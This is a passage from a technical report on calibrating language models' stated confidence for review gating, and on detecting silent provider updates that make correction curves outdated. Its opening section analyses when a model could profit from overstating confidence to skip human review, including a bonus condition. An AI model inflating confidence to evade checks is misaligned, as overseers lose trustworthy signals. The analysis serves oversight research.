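which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for a penalty of 9 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, stated confidence barely changed, and the models went on answering almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated 67% confidence on average, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched this rule only 26% of the time. Models that ignore a penalty of 100 points seem unlikely to shade their confidence to avoid a check.

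However, Wang and colleagues' penalty depended only on the answer, so a model couldn't gain by changing its stated confidence, whereas in the game the fee depended on stated confidence. The game is closer to a service where high stated confidence lets an answer skip review, although few deployers tell a model that it profits from this, and the game results come from a single model.

A model's stated confidence could also drift without the model acting strategically. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The pattern held in four ordinary models and four reasoning models. If stated confidence partly reflects willingness to commit, training or prompts that make a model more willing to answer may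 raise its confidence without making it more accurate.

Asking a model for its confidence can change its behavior. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that had to give a confidence score with each answer were easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

Training is where a bad incentive could do the most damage. Suppose a developer penalizes misstated confidence with the Brier score, but the model also earns a bonus $B$ whenever its confidence reaches the review threshold $\tau$. If its true chance of being right is $p$, below the threshold, raising its stated confidence to $\tau$ costs $(\tau-p)^2$ on average. Overstating therefore pays whenever

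$$B > (\tau - p)^2.$$

With a threshold of 90% and a true chance of 80%, any bonus above 0.01 is enough. The developer needn't intend the bonus, since feedback from users who prefer answers without a delay for checking would have the same effect.

The choice of scoring rule matters as well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares two rewards that each combine a point for a right answer with a penalty for misstated confidence. With the Brier penalty, an honest model earns $p^2$ on average, so a more accurate answer always earns more. With a logarithmic penalty, it earns

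$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative for any $p$ between zero and about 65%. A model could earn zero, and so do better, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

An incentive can also make confidence more informative. In a pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency on their predictions, and the predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time. These models gained only when they were right, unlike the agent in Arghal and colleagues' game, which gained when it was believed.

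The evidence gives little reason to expect deliberate overstatement from a model that has no information about the review rule and receives no reward for passing it. A deployer can stay close to these conditions by keeping the threshold and its consequences out of the prompt and by not training the model on which answers passed.

### How people read confidence

For a human overseer, the wording of an answer can matter as much as the confidence number attached to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people's estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities, which participants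 couldn't see. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only readers who can check the answer. When the model's wording matched its token probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high ones, people estimated the model's accuracy better but did not answer the questions better themselves. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

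Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models word their confidence in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 49% of such answers. Bilingual participants then saw the opening words of replies to hard geography questions and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied heavily on confident wording in every language and were more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English.

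A correction curve changes only the number, so a reader may see "70%" next to "It's definitely". Removing the confident phrase may not help, because research cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. The deployer would have to reword the answer to match the corrected confidence.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corrected confidence scores change what people do. The models were small neural networks that predict rain and loan repayment, not language models. In the rain experiment, 150 people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, and in the loan experiment, 175 people acted as bank officers. Isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. People's decisions followed the corrected scores about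 as closely as the original ones, and people trusted both about equally.

A further adjustment did make people's decisions follow the predictions more closely in both experiments. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and by the study's formula a reported 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers therefore showed roughly 90% when the corrected probability was 79%.

These results are weak evidence against showing corrected numbers. The original errors were small, whereas the stated confidence of many language models is off by 0.3 or more. The researchers also measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, which would not change if someone canceled too readily by the same amount every day. The adjusted numbers are no longer calibrated, so a deployer who shows them to people shouldn't feed them to software.

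People can learn to correct a model's confidence themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds each with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed at 50%. In each round, participants saw the AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right, and then learned the result.

| The AI's confidence | Accuracy, first ten trials | Accuracy, last ten trials |
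|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe what people learned as a slope and an offset applied to the log-odds of the stated confidence, which is the formula for Platt scaling. When confidence was reversed, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

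Learning would probably be much slower with a real language model, because the simulated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while the best AUROC in Shen's study was 0.655. Reviewers also seldom find out at once whether an answer was right. Each participant saw only one AI, so the study can't show whether people can remember separate corrections for several models. A reviewer who has already learned to read 95% as 70% may keep discounting after the displayed figure is corrected to 70%, so a deployer should announce the change.

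Withholding a doubtful answer also carries risks. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues (2025) found that clinicians missed more diagnoses and treatments when told that a model had abstained than when they had no model. A deployer therefore can't assume that a person will handle a question as well after a model abstains as they would have without the model.

### What can improve the ranking

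Better discrimination requires information that the stated number doesn't contain. One source is to ask the same question again. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined two signals from repeated answers, the share that agree with the most common answer and the average confidence stated in that answer:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\,(\text{agreement}) + \tfrac12\,(\text{average stated confidence}).$$

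If two answers agree and the model gives them confidences of 90% and 80%, the score is 0.925. If they disagree and the model's final answer is the one with 90% confidence, the score is 0.70. The table gives the average AUROC for three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions.

| Signal | Math | Other technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
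| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two answers with both signals beat eight answers with either signal alone, so a deployer can get most of the benefit by generating two answers per question instead of one. The ranking stayed weak in some subjects, such as law, where AUROC rose only from 0.574 to 0.654.

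*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated answers can agree on the same mistake, so repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. It also found that one fixed mixture of signals didn't work for both model families it tested, so a deployer should check the equal weights on each model's marked answers. Grimbly found that quadrupling the number of samples raised AUROC by at most 0.024 in African languages, where the models often lacked the ability to answer.

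Overseers can also use signals from inside the model. Token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did in Grimbly's English tests, and probes can read a model's internal activity directly. Kumaran found that a model's internal state just after it answered predicted whether it would later abstain, before anyone had offered it the choice. A deployer would still have to test whether that state also predicts errors. Many paid services reveal neither token probabilities nor internal activity.

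A second model can assess the first one's answers, as Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state extra confidence in their own answers, which is one argument for using a separate assessor. But if that excess is the same for right and wrong answers, removing it would improve calibration without changing how the answers rank by confidence. A second model improves the ranking only if it can recognize some of the first one's mistakes, which is more likely if it knows more about the subject or can look things up.

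Each of these signals needs its own correction curve. A combined score of 0.925 doesn't mean a 92.5% chance of being right, and a curve fitted on stated confidence alone doesn't apply to it. The deployer can reuse the marked answers only if the new signal is available for them. For repeated sampling, that requires running the same questions again.

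## Does a model update invalidate the curve?

A correction curve is untested on the new version after a model update, and it may be badly wrong. The curve records how often the old version was right at each level of stated confidence, and the new version may state different confidence, answer more questions correctly, or both. The direction of the error is hard to guess because newer models are sometimes better calibrated than older ones and sometimes worse. Some updates change very little, but a deployer can't know that without grading some of the new version's answers.

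### What can change without the deployer acting

Software that uses a commercial model sends each request to a named model. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version, such as deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe many ways in which a service can change while the name stays the same. These matter most for a correction curve:

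| Change | What the provider does |
|---|---|
| New version behind an alias | Points the same name to a different model |
| Further training | Adjusts the model's parameters after release |
| Quantization | Runs a lower-precision copy of the model to save money |
| Reasoning effort | Changes how much computation the model spends on an answer |
| Hidden system prompt | Edits instructions that the model reads before the user's request |
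| Routing | Sends some requests to another model |

These changes probably affect a curve by different amounts. Quantization had small effects in Tao and colleagues' tests of Qwen3. Reasoning effort may matter more, judging by GPT-5's scores in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests. An edit to a hidden system prompt could affect the curve as much as an edit to the deployer's own prompt, but the deployer wouldn't see it.

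A change in routing can make a curve wrong even if no model changes. Suppose a service sends 80% of requests to a model that is right 90% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and the rest to a cheaper model that is right 60% of the time at that level. If both models state 95% equally often, a curve fitted on the mixture corrects 95% to 84%. If the provider sends half the requests to the cheaper model at busy hours, the correct value then is 75%.

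Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but that the provider doesn't disclose. When a provider announces a change, the deployer can plan to fit a new curve, but after a silent update the software keeps applying the old one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes the same problem in fairness audits, where nothing in an old result shows that it has expired.

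A snapshot keeps the provider from moving the name to a new version, but the provider can still change how it runs the model. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers also change safety policies and infrastructure without changing the model's address, and the model may then refuse requests it used to answer. Snapshots also expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, so anyone still using it there had to switch models and needed a new curve.

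### How often models change silently

The model behind an alias can change often. Abraham and Bucknall found that deepseek-chat pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months, about one every two months. DeepSeek recorded these changes in its release notes, but a deployer who didn't read them would have seen only an unchanged name. Only two of the nine developers in the study published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

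*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of unannounced changes. The researchers sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and checked for shifts in the token probabilities of the reply. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Most of the changes were to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download but which many companies also run as a service. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

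Their total works out to 0.86 changes per service per year. At that rate, the service behind a curve has about a one in five chance of changing within three months. The rate varied widely between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 services for a combined 6.9 years. OpenAI's record is reassuring, but it's too short to rule out a true rate as high as about 0.4 a year.

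These figures don't show how many curves would have failed. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in token probabilities may leave stated confidence unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues were also limited to monitoring services that return token probabilities.

Liu (2026), *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a sharper change. Liu used the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to judge another model's answers, and measured how far the answering styles it rewarded on text tasks carried over to visual ones. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026, averaging 1.18, but exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

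The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Liu reached the model through another company's service, which might have changed what it delivered or had a fault. When Liu repeated the experiment on June 27 through a different service, the effect was back at about 1. This is a single case, and Liu didn't measure confidence in answers, but it shows that buying access through an intermediary adds a possible source of change for deployers to consider.

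### OpenAI's models on Humanity's Last Exam

The table below shows how much calibration can change between successive models from one developer. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, April 2025) compared four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam. The first four rows come from that paper, and the later ones come from the Scale Labs leaderboard for the same exam. The calibration error is the leaderboard's root-mean-square measure.

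| OpenAI model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | not published | 50 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | not published | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | not published | 38 |

(The first four errors are up to three points smaller than the gap between confidence and accuracy, which exact figures wouldn't allow, so they are approximate.)

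Accuracy rose from o3 to GPT-5, but calibration error also rose, from 34 to 50, so a deployer who expected each release to be better calibrated than the last would have been wrong at that step. The comparison resembles a deployer's move to the provider's latest model, but it isn't a clean series of updates to one product, because the models differ in size and reasoning effort as well as age.

o3's low error was also less impressive than it looked. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. For o3, this gave an error of 36, not significantly different from the 34 with its own confidence. o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly over the scale, which lowers the error on a very hard exam even if the confidence is unrelated to which answers are right.

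By late 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39, so large calibration errors have persisted at much higher accuracy. The ranking for HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the exam's questions released in September 2026, gives only accuracy, such as 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These errors are evidence that confidence changes between versions, but they don't show how wrong an old curve would be. o1 was right on 8% of questions and stated about 93% confidence on most of them, so its curve would correct nearly all its stated confidences to about 8%. o3's confidence hardly tracked its accuracy, so the best correction was about 20% at every level. Calibration error fell by 49 points from o1 to o3, but o1's curve would have been about 12 points too low for o3, assuming the curve stayed flat at the lower confidence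 levels, where o1 had little data.

An old curve can also stop fitting when the new model has a similar calibration error. The calibration errors of o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro are 34 and 38, but GPT-5.4 Pro is more than twice as accurate. A flat curve that set the confidence of every answer to o3's accuracy would therefore be 24 points too low on average for GPT-5.4 Pro.

On easy questions, o3 also differed from its predecessors. Han and colleagues tested the same four models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, and each got about 96% to 97% right. o1 and o3-mini stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer, while o3 stated 84% on average. A curve fitted on o1's answers would have had almost no data at the lower confidence levels that o3 used.

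Asking models to explain their confidence score reduced o3's error on these problems from 24 to 9, but left the other models' calibration unchanged. A prompt edit that doesn't affect one version's calibration may therefore change the next version's.

### Other evidence from updates

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also concluded that newer models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the newest Google models in their test, yet it had a worse Brier score than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Flash-Lite is a cheaper kind of model than either, so part of the difference may come from that.

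The two most recent Claude Opus models tested, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had nearly equal accuracy, but Opus 4.6 had roughly half the expected calibration error (ECE). Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so a curve that lowered its confidence, as most curves fitted on overconfident models do, would have made its calibration worse.

Other updates seem to change little. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 46, and Opus 4.7 had 36.2% and 47. A curve measured on Opus 4.6 might well have remained valid for Opus 4.7, though similar averages don't prove that the two versions were right equally often at each confidence level.

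There is more evidence on how updates affect accuracy. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) reports a 2023 case study in which five GPT-3.5 models labeled online comments as toxic or not, using four prompts and two sets of comments. The study compared each model with every later one, as if updating from the older to the newer, and accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of model pair, prompt and comment set. If we count only steps from one release to the next, the published accuracies show a fall in half the cases (16 of 32).

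In one of those steps, the alias gpt-3.5-turbo switched from a March 2023 snapshot to a June one. Accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included examples. Two deployers using the same alias with different prompts could therefore have needed to move their curves in opposite directions. Ma and colleagues also found that the June model gave less consistent answers to a repeated question, and they warned that an update can affect calibration even when accuracy is similar.

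These models are old, but newer releases don't always improve either. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested three successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models on 14 comparisons with human survey data. The two older releases each predicted the direction of 13 relationships correctly, while the newest predicted only 10. The sample is very small, and the task was to predict survey results, not to report confidence in an answer.

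### Has anyone tested an old curve on a new version?

No published study appears to have fitted a correction curve to one release's stated confidence and tested it on the next release. In the closest work, *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from three open models. They trained small add-ons that made early checkpoints state their confidence in answers to trivia questions, then attached those add-ons to later checkpoints.

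The table compares them with add-ons trained directly on the later checkpoints. The last two columns cover only questions that one later checkpoint answered correctly and another got wrong. All figures are AUROCs.

| Model | All questions, trained early | All questions, trained late | Changed questions, trained early | Changed questions, trained late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
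| Marin 8B | 0.834 | 0.901 | 0.806 | 0.840 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.860 | 0.898 | 0.688 | 0.827 |

The old add-ons still worked fairly well overall, but they were worse than the new ones in every comparison. For Olmo 3 32B, the loss was much larger on the questions where the model's knowledge had changed.

Overall scores can hide this problem. Wang and colleagues also reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers, unchanged, for later checkpoints' answers to the same questions. This gave an AUROC of about 0.83 on all questions, because the checkpoints mostly knew the same facts. On the changed questions, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, because each question kept the same confidence score whether the checkpoint answering it was right or wrong.

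The results are mildly encouraging about keeping some older confidence methods, but they provide little evidence about correction curves. The add-ons could use the model's internal activity, and the table measures ranking and not calibration. All the checkpoints also came from pretraining, while commercial updates often involve later training stages, which can change stated confidence directly.

### What an outdated curve does

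Suppose the old version of a model was right 70% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, so the curve corrects 95% to 70%. The overseer accepts answers with a corrected confidence of at least 80% and sends the rest to reviewers. The new version is right 92% of the time when it states 95%, but the software still uses the old curve. The second row shows the same change in reverse.

| Old version right at 95 | New version right at 95 | Old curve gives | What happens to 1,000 new answers at 95 |
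|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 70 | Reviewers check all of them and find 80 errors |
| 92% | 70% | 92 | The overseer accepts all of them, including 300 errors |

When the model improves, keeping the old curve wastes reviewers' time. Of 1,000 answers held for review, 920 are now correct, so reviewers find fewer than one error in every ten checks, down from three. A new curve would let all 1,000 through without review, including the 80 wrong ones.

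When the model gets worse, an overseer using the old curve accepts 300 errors while expecting 80. This is usually more dangerous than sending too many good answers to review, and it is harder to notice. Reviewers may see that something has changed if most of the answers they check are good, but nobody checks the answers the overseer accepts.

*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) measured a case of overcorrection. The researchers fitted an isotonic curve to a Mistral model's confidence before it retrieved extra evidence, then applied the curve to its confidence afterward. In the highest confidence group, the model's stated confidence averaged 93.0% and it was right 78.9% of the time, so it was 14 points overconfident without correction. The outdated curve lowered its confidence to 55.7%, which made it 23 points underconfident. The model hadn't changed,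 but an update that makes answers more accurate could have the same effect.

### Why a better model can still make a curve wrong

It might seem that a more accurate model can only make an old curve too cautious. That is true if the new version states the same confidence as the old one and is right more often at every level. But an update can also change how often the model uses each level. Let $s_c$ be the share of answers with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the success rate at that level, which is what the curve estimates. Overall accuracy is then

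$$a = \sum_c s_c\,g(c).$$

Accuracy can rise while the success rate at a particular level falls. Suppose each version answers 1,000 questions:

| Version | Answers at 95 | Right at 95 | Answers at 70 | Right at 70 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 70.0% |
| New | 900 | 738 (82%) | 100 | 40 (40%) | 77.8% |

The new version is almost eight points more accurate, but its confidence is now 95% on many answers where the old version's would have been 70%. The old curve corrects 95% to 90%, which is eight points above the new version's actual accuracy at that level. An overseer who accepts every answer at 95% would have let through 50 errors with the old version and would let through 162 with the new one. A provider's announcement that accuracy has improved therefore doesn't show whether the old curve is now too high or too low.

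An update also changes which questions a model answers correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, which the test marks as correct, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, after each of five updates, the new model failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old one had solved. The old model's confidence only partly predicted which answers would go wrong.

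A curve can remain accurate despite such reversals if the success rate at each confidence level stays the same. The deployer can't check this with the old version's marks, but can put the same questions to the new version and mark its replies against the same reference answers. Until there are enough marked replies, the old curve can replace the family average as the starting point for partial pooling. It should get little weight after a major release, given how much OpenAI's models changed between o1 and o3.

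## How can a deployer tell that a curve no longer fits?

A deployer can tell that a correction curve no longer fits only by marking new answers. Without marking any, the deployer can compare the model's replies to fixed prompts with its earlier replies to see whether the model has changed, and count how often it states each confidence level to see whether its stated confidence has shifted. A change in either is a reason to mark more answers, but both tests can miss a change in calibration or raise a false alarm.

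Suppose a model states 95% confidence in most answers, and the curve corrects this to 70%. The table shows how four events would affect each measure.

| Event | Replies to fixed prompts | Stated confidence | Accuracy at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider moves the same model to new hardware | May change | Same | Still 70% |
| A new version states 95% as often but is right less often | Change | Same | Falls to 60% |
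| Users ask harder questions and the model still states 95% | Same | Same | Falls to 60% |
| Users ask harder questions and the model states 95% less often | Same | Changes | Still 70% |

The curve is wrong in the second and third cases, and only the last column separates them from the other two.

### Has the model changed?

A language model can reply differently to the same prompt even when nothing about it has changed, so one different reply proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole samples of replies instead. They collect several replies to each prompt from a reference version and from the service under test. For any two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which the text matches. If $s_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{test}}$ are the average matches within each sample, and $s_{\text{cross}}$ is the average match between a reply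 from one and a reply from the other, then

$$\text{distance} = s_{\text{ref}} + s_{\text{test}} - 2\,s_{\text{cross}}.$$

If both samples come from the same model, the distance is close to zero. If replies match at 20 positions within each sample but at only 16 between the samples, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 16) = 8. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 8, a deployer can shuffle the replies between the two samples many times and count how often the distance is 8 or more.

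With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024. It flagged 11 as different from the models Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

The test is weaker for closely related models, and many updates replace one such model with another. It always distinguished models from different families, but it failed to distinguish Llama-3 8B from Llama-3.1 8B about a quarter of the time. It failed equally often with the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, although the 70B model was clearly better calibrated in Tao and colleagues' tests.

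If the model's parameters are public, the deployer can use a local copy as the reference. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of this kind that needs only one reply per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the local copy.

Later methods are cheap enough to run every day. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest sampling temperature, a model normally starts its reply with the same token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and only one of the two tokens still appears. Each check sends five such prompts three times each.

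Daily checks over 23 days detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. One matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. That is about 2.4 changes per service per year across all 53 services, nearly three times the rate Chauvin and colleagues found in their 2025 study, though the two studies covered different services and the later one was short.

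### What a change in the replies can and can't show

Tests this sensitive also react to changes that may not affect calibration. The 2026 method could usually detect a single training step on one example. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares replies every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a service run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another company, nearly every check of one model raised an alarm, so alarms there were almost useless for telling whether a curve still fit.

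A larger difference in replies doesn't reliably mean a larger difference in accuracy either. On programming problems, the distance Gao and colleagues used explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. Some pairs were far apart because both versions were nearly always wrong, but in different ways. None of these studies measured stated confidence, so it's unknown how often a detected difference in replies coincides with a curve that no longer fits.

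Replies to test prompts can also stay the same while calibration changes. A provider may send difficult requests to another model, which a short test prompt would never reach. Chauvin and colleagues also warn that a provider could recognize monitoring prompts and keep answering those consistently. If users' questions have become harder, calibration can change even though the model hasn't, so no test of the model alone will reveal the problem.

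### Has stated confidence moved?

A deployer can measure the share of answers at each confidence level and compare it with an earlier period. The samples are large because they come from ordinary traffic. If a service gives 2,000 answers a week and half of them carry 95% confidence, that share typically changes by about 1.6 percentage points from one week to the next by chance, so a change of five points would stand out.

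This test often misses changes in accuracy. Shen's models usually stated high confidence whether they were accurate or not, so replacing one of the most accurate with one of the least accurate might barely change the typical stated confidence.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the curve no longer fits when it does. This can happen when users ask harder questions and the model correctly lowers its stated confidence. To check, the deployer can rerun a fixed set of questions. If stated confidence has changed in live traffic but not on the fixed set, the users' questions have probably changed and the model probably hasn't. The deployer should still mark some answers, especially if the model now uses confidence levels for which the curve had little data.

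### Has accuracy moved at a given confidence?

Suppose the model used to be right 70% of the time when it stated 95%, and the deployer wants to notice a fall to 60%. Two choices determine how many marked answers this takes. The usual ones are a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting both rises and falls, and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If the old rate $p_0$ is known exactly and the new rate is $p_1$, the number needed is

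$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\bigr)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For a fall from 70% to 60%, the numerator is (0.898 + 0.412)², or about 1.72, and dividing by 0.01 gives 172 answers.

The old rate is also an estimate, however. If the deployer estimates both rates from samples of equal size, with $\bar p$ as their average, each sample needs

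$$n = \frac{\bigl(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\bigr)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2},$$

which comes to 356. Small changes take far more marking than large ones:

| Change in accuracy | Answers needed, old rate known | Answers needed in each sample, both estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 676 | 1,377 |
| 70% to 60% | 172 | 356 |
| 70% to 50% | 44 | 93 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 199 |

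These are marked answers at one confidence level. If only a fifth of the answers carry 95% confidence, the deployer must either mark about 860 randomly chosen answers to get 172 at that level, or mark only answers at that level.

A curve fitted on 200 answers is a weak baseline for this comparison. Even if all 200 were stated with 95% confidence, the old accuracy would be so uncertain that detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take more than 1,000 new answers. Asking both versions the same questions is more efficient. Suppose the new version gets 15% of the questions wrong that the old one got right, and corrects the old one's mistakes on another 5%. Accuracy again falls by ten points, but about 155 questions are enough to detect it, because questions that both versions get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. This works best when both versions state the same confidence on nearly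 every question. Otherwise, the deployer has to compare accuracy at each confidence level separately.

An overall measure of calibration can hide errors that cancel out. Khan and Misri tested the small model Laya and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.073 over all questions. But the model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on the larger group with three to five options. Averaging the ECE over the groups gave 0.143. Applying a single temperature to all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173. A deployer should therefore check the main kinds of question separately, with enough marked answers in each.

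### Can a signal pick out the answers that got worse?

Marking would take less work if some signal identified the questions on which an update had made the model worse. Sheng and Lu looked for one in August 2026, in the study that supplied the earlier loudest-animal example. They tested seven kinds of signal on five updates and six sets of questions, and none worked best throughout.

On multiple-choice questions and grade-school math, the new model's own confidence, measured from token probabilities, was usually the best guide. On programming and harder math, it often helped to compare the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to the same text. Even there, the best signal depended on the update, and combining signals rarely beat the best single one.

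The results for confidence also depended on graded answers, which a deployer may not have. On MMLU-Pro's academic questions, the new model's confidence identified newly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 when Sheng and Lu included only questions that the old model had answered correctly. The AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when they included all the questions. Low confidence probably also flags questions that both versions get wrong, so it can't show what the update changed.

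Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they discuss in detail, only one brought a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the old model's mistakes on questions the new one could answer offset the benefit. Many deployers of commercial models also couldn't use the signals, which require token probabilities or internal activity.

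### Testing repeatedly

If a deployer runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on new answers every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even if nothing changes. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, point out that ordinary calibration tests are valid only when the evaluation period is fixed in advance. They propose e-values, which let a deployer check the results after every answer.

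An e-value works like a bet against the curve. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, give the payoff for one prediction. If the curve gives $p$ and the bettor suspects that the true rate is $q$, the stake is multiplied by

$$\frac{q}{p}\ \text{ for a right answer,}\qquad \frac{1-q}{1-p}\ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

Suppose the curve predicts that 70% of answers will be right, but the deployer suspects 60%. The deployer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.6/0.7, or 0.857, after each right answer and by 0.4/0.3, or 1.333, after each wrong one. If the curve is correct, the average multiplier is 0.7 × 0.857 + 0.3 × 1.333 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the deployer treats a stake of 20 as an alarm, the chance of a false alarm over the whole period is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter how often the deployer checks.

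If accuracy has fallen to 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 140 marked answers on average, and within about 200 answers in 80% of cases. An ordinary one-sided test, with a sample size fixed in advance, needs 136 answers to have the same 80% chance of detecting the fall. The stake method needs more answers to reach 80% because it lets the deployer stop at any time.

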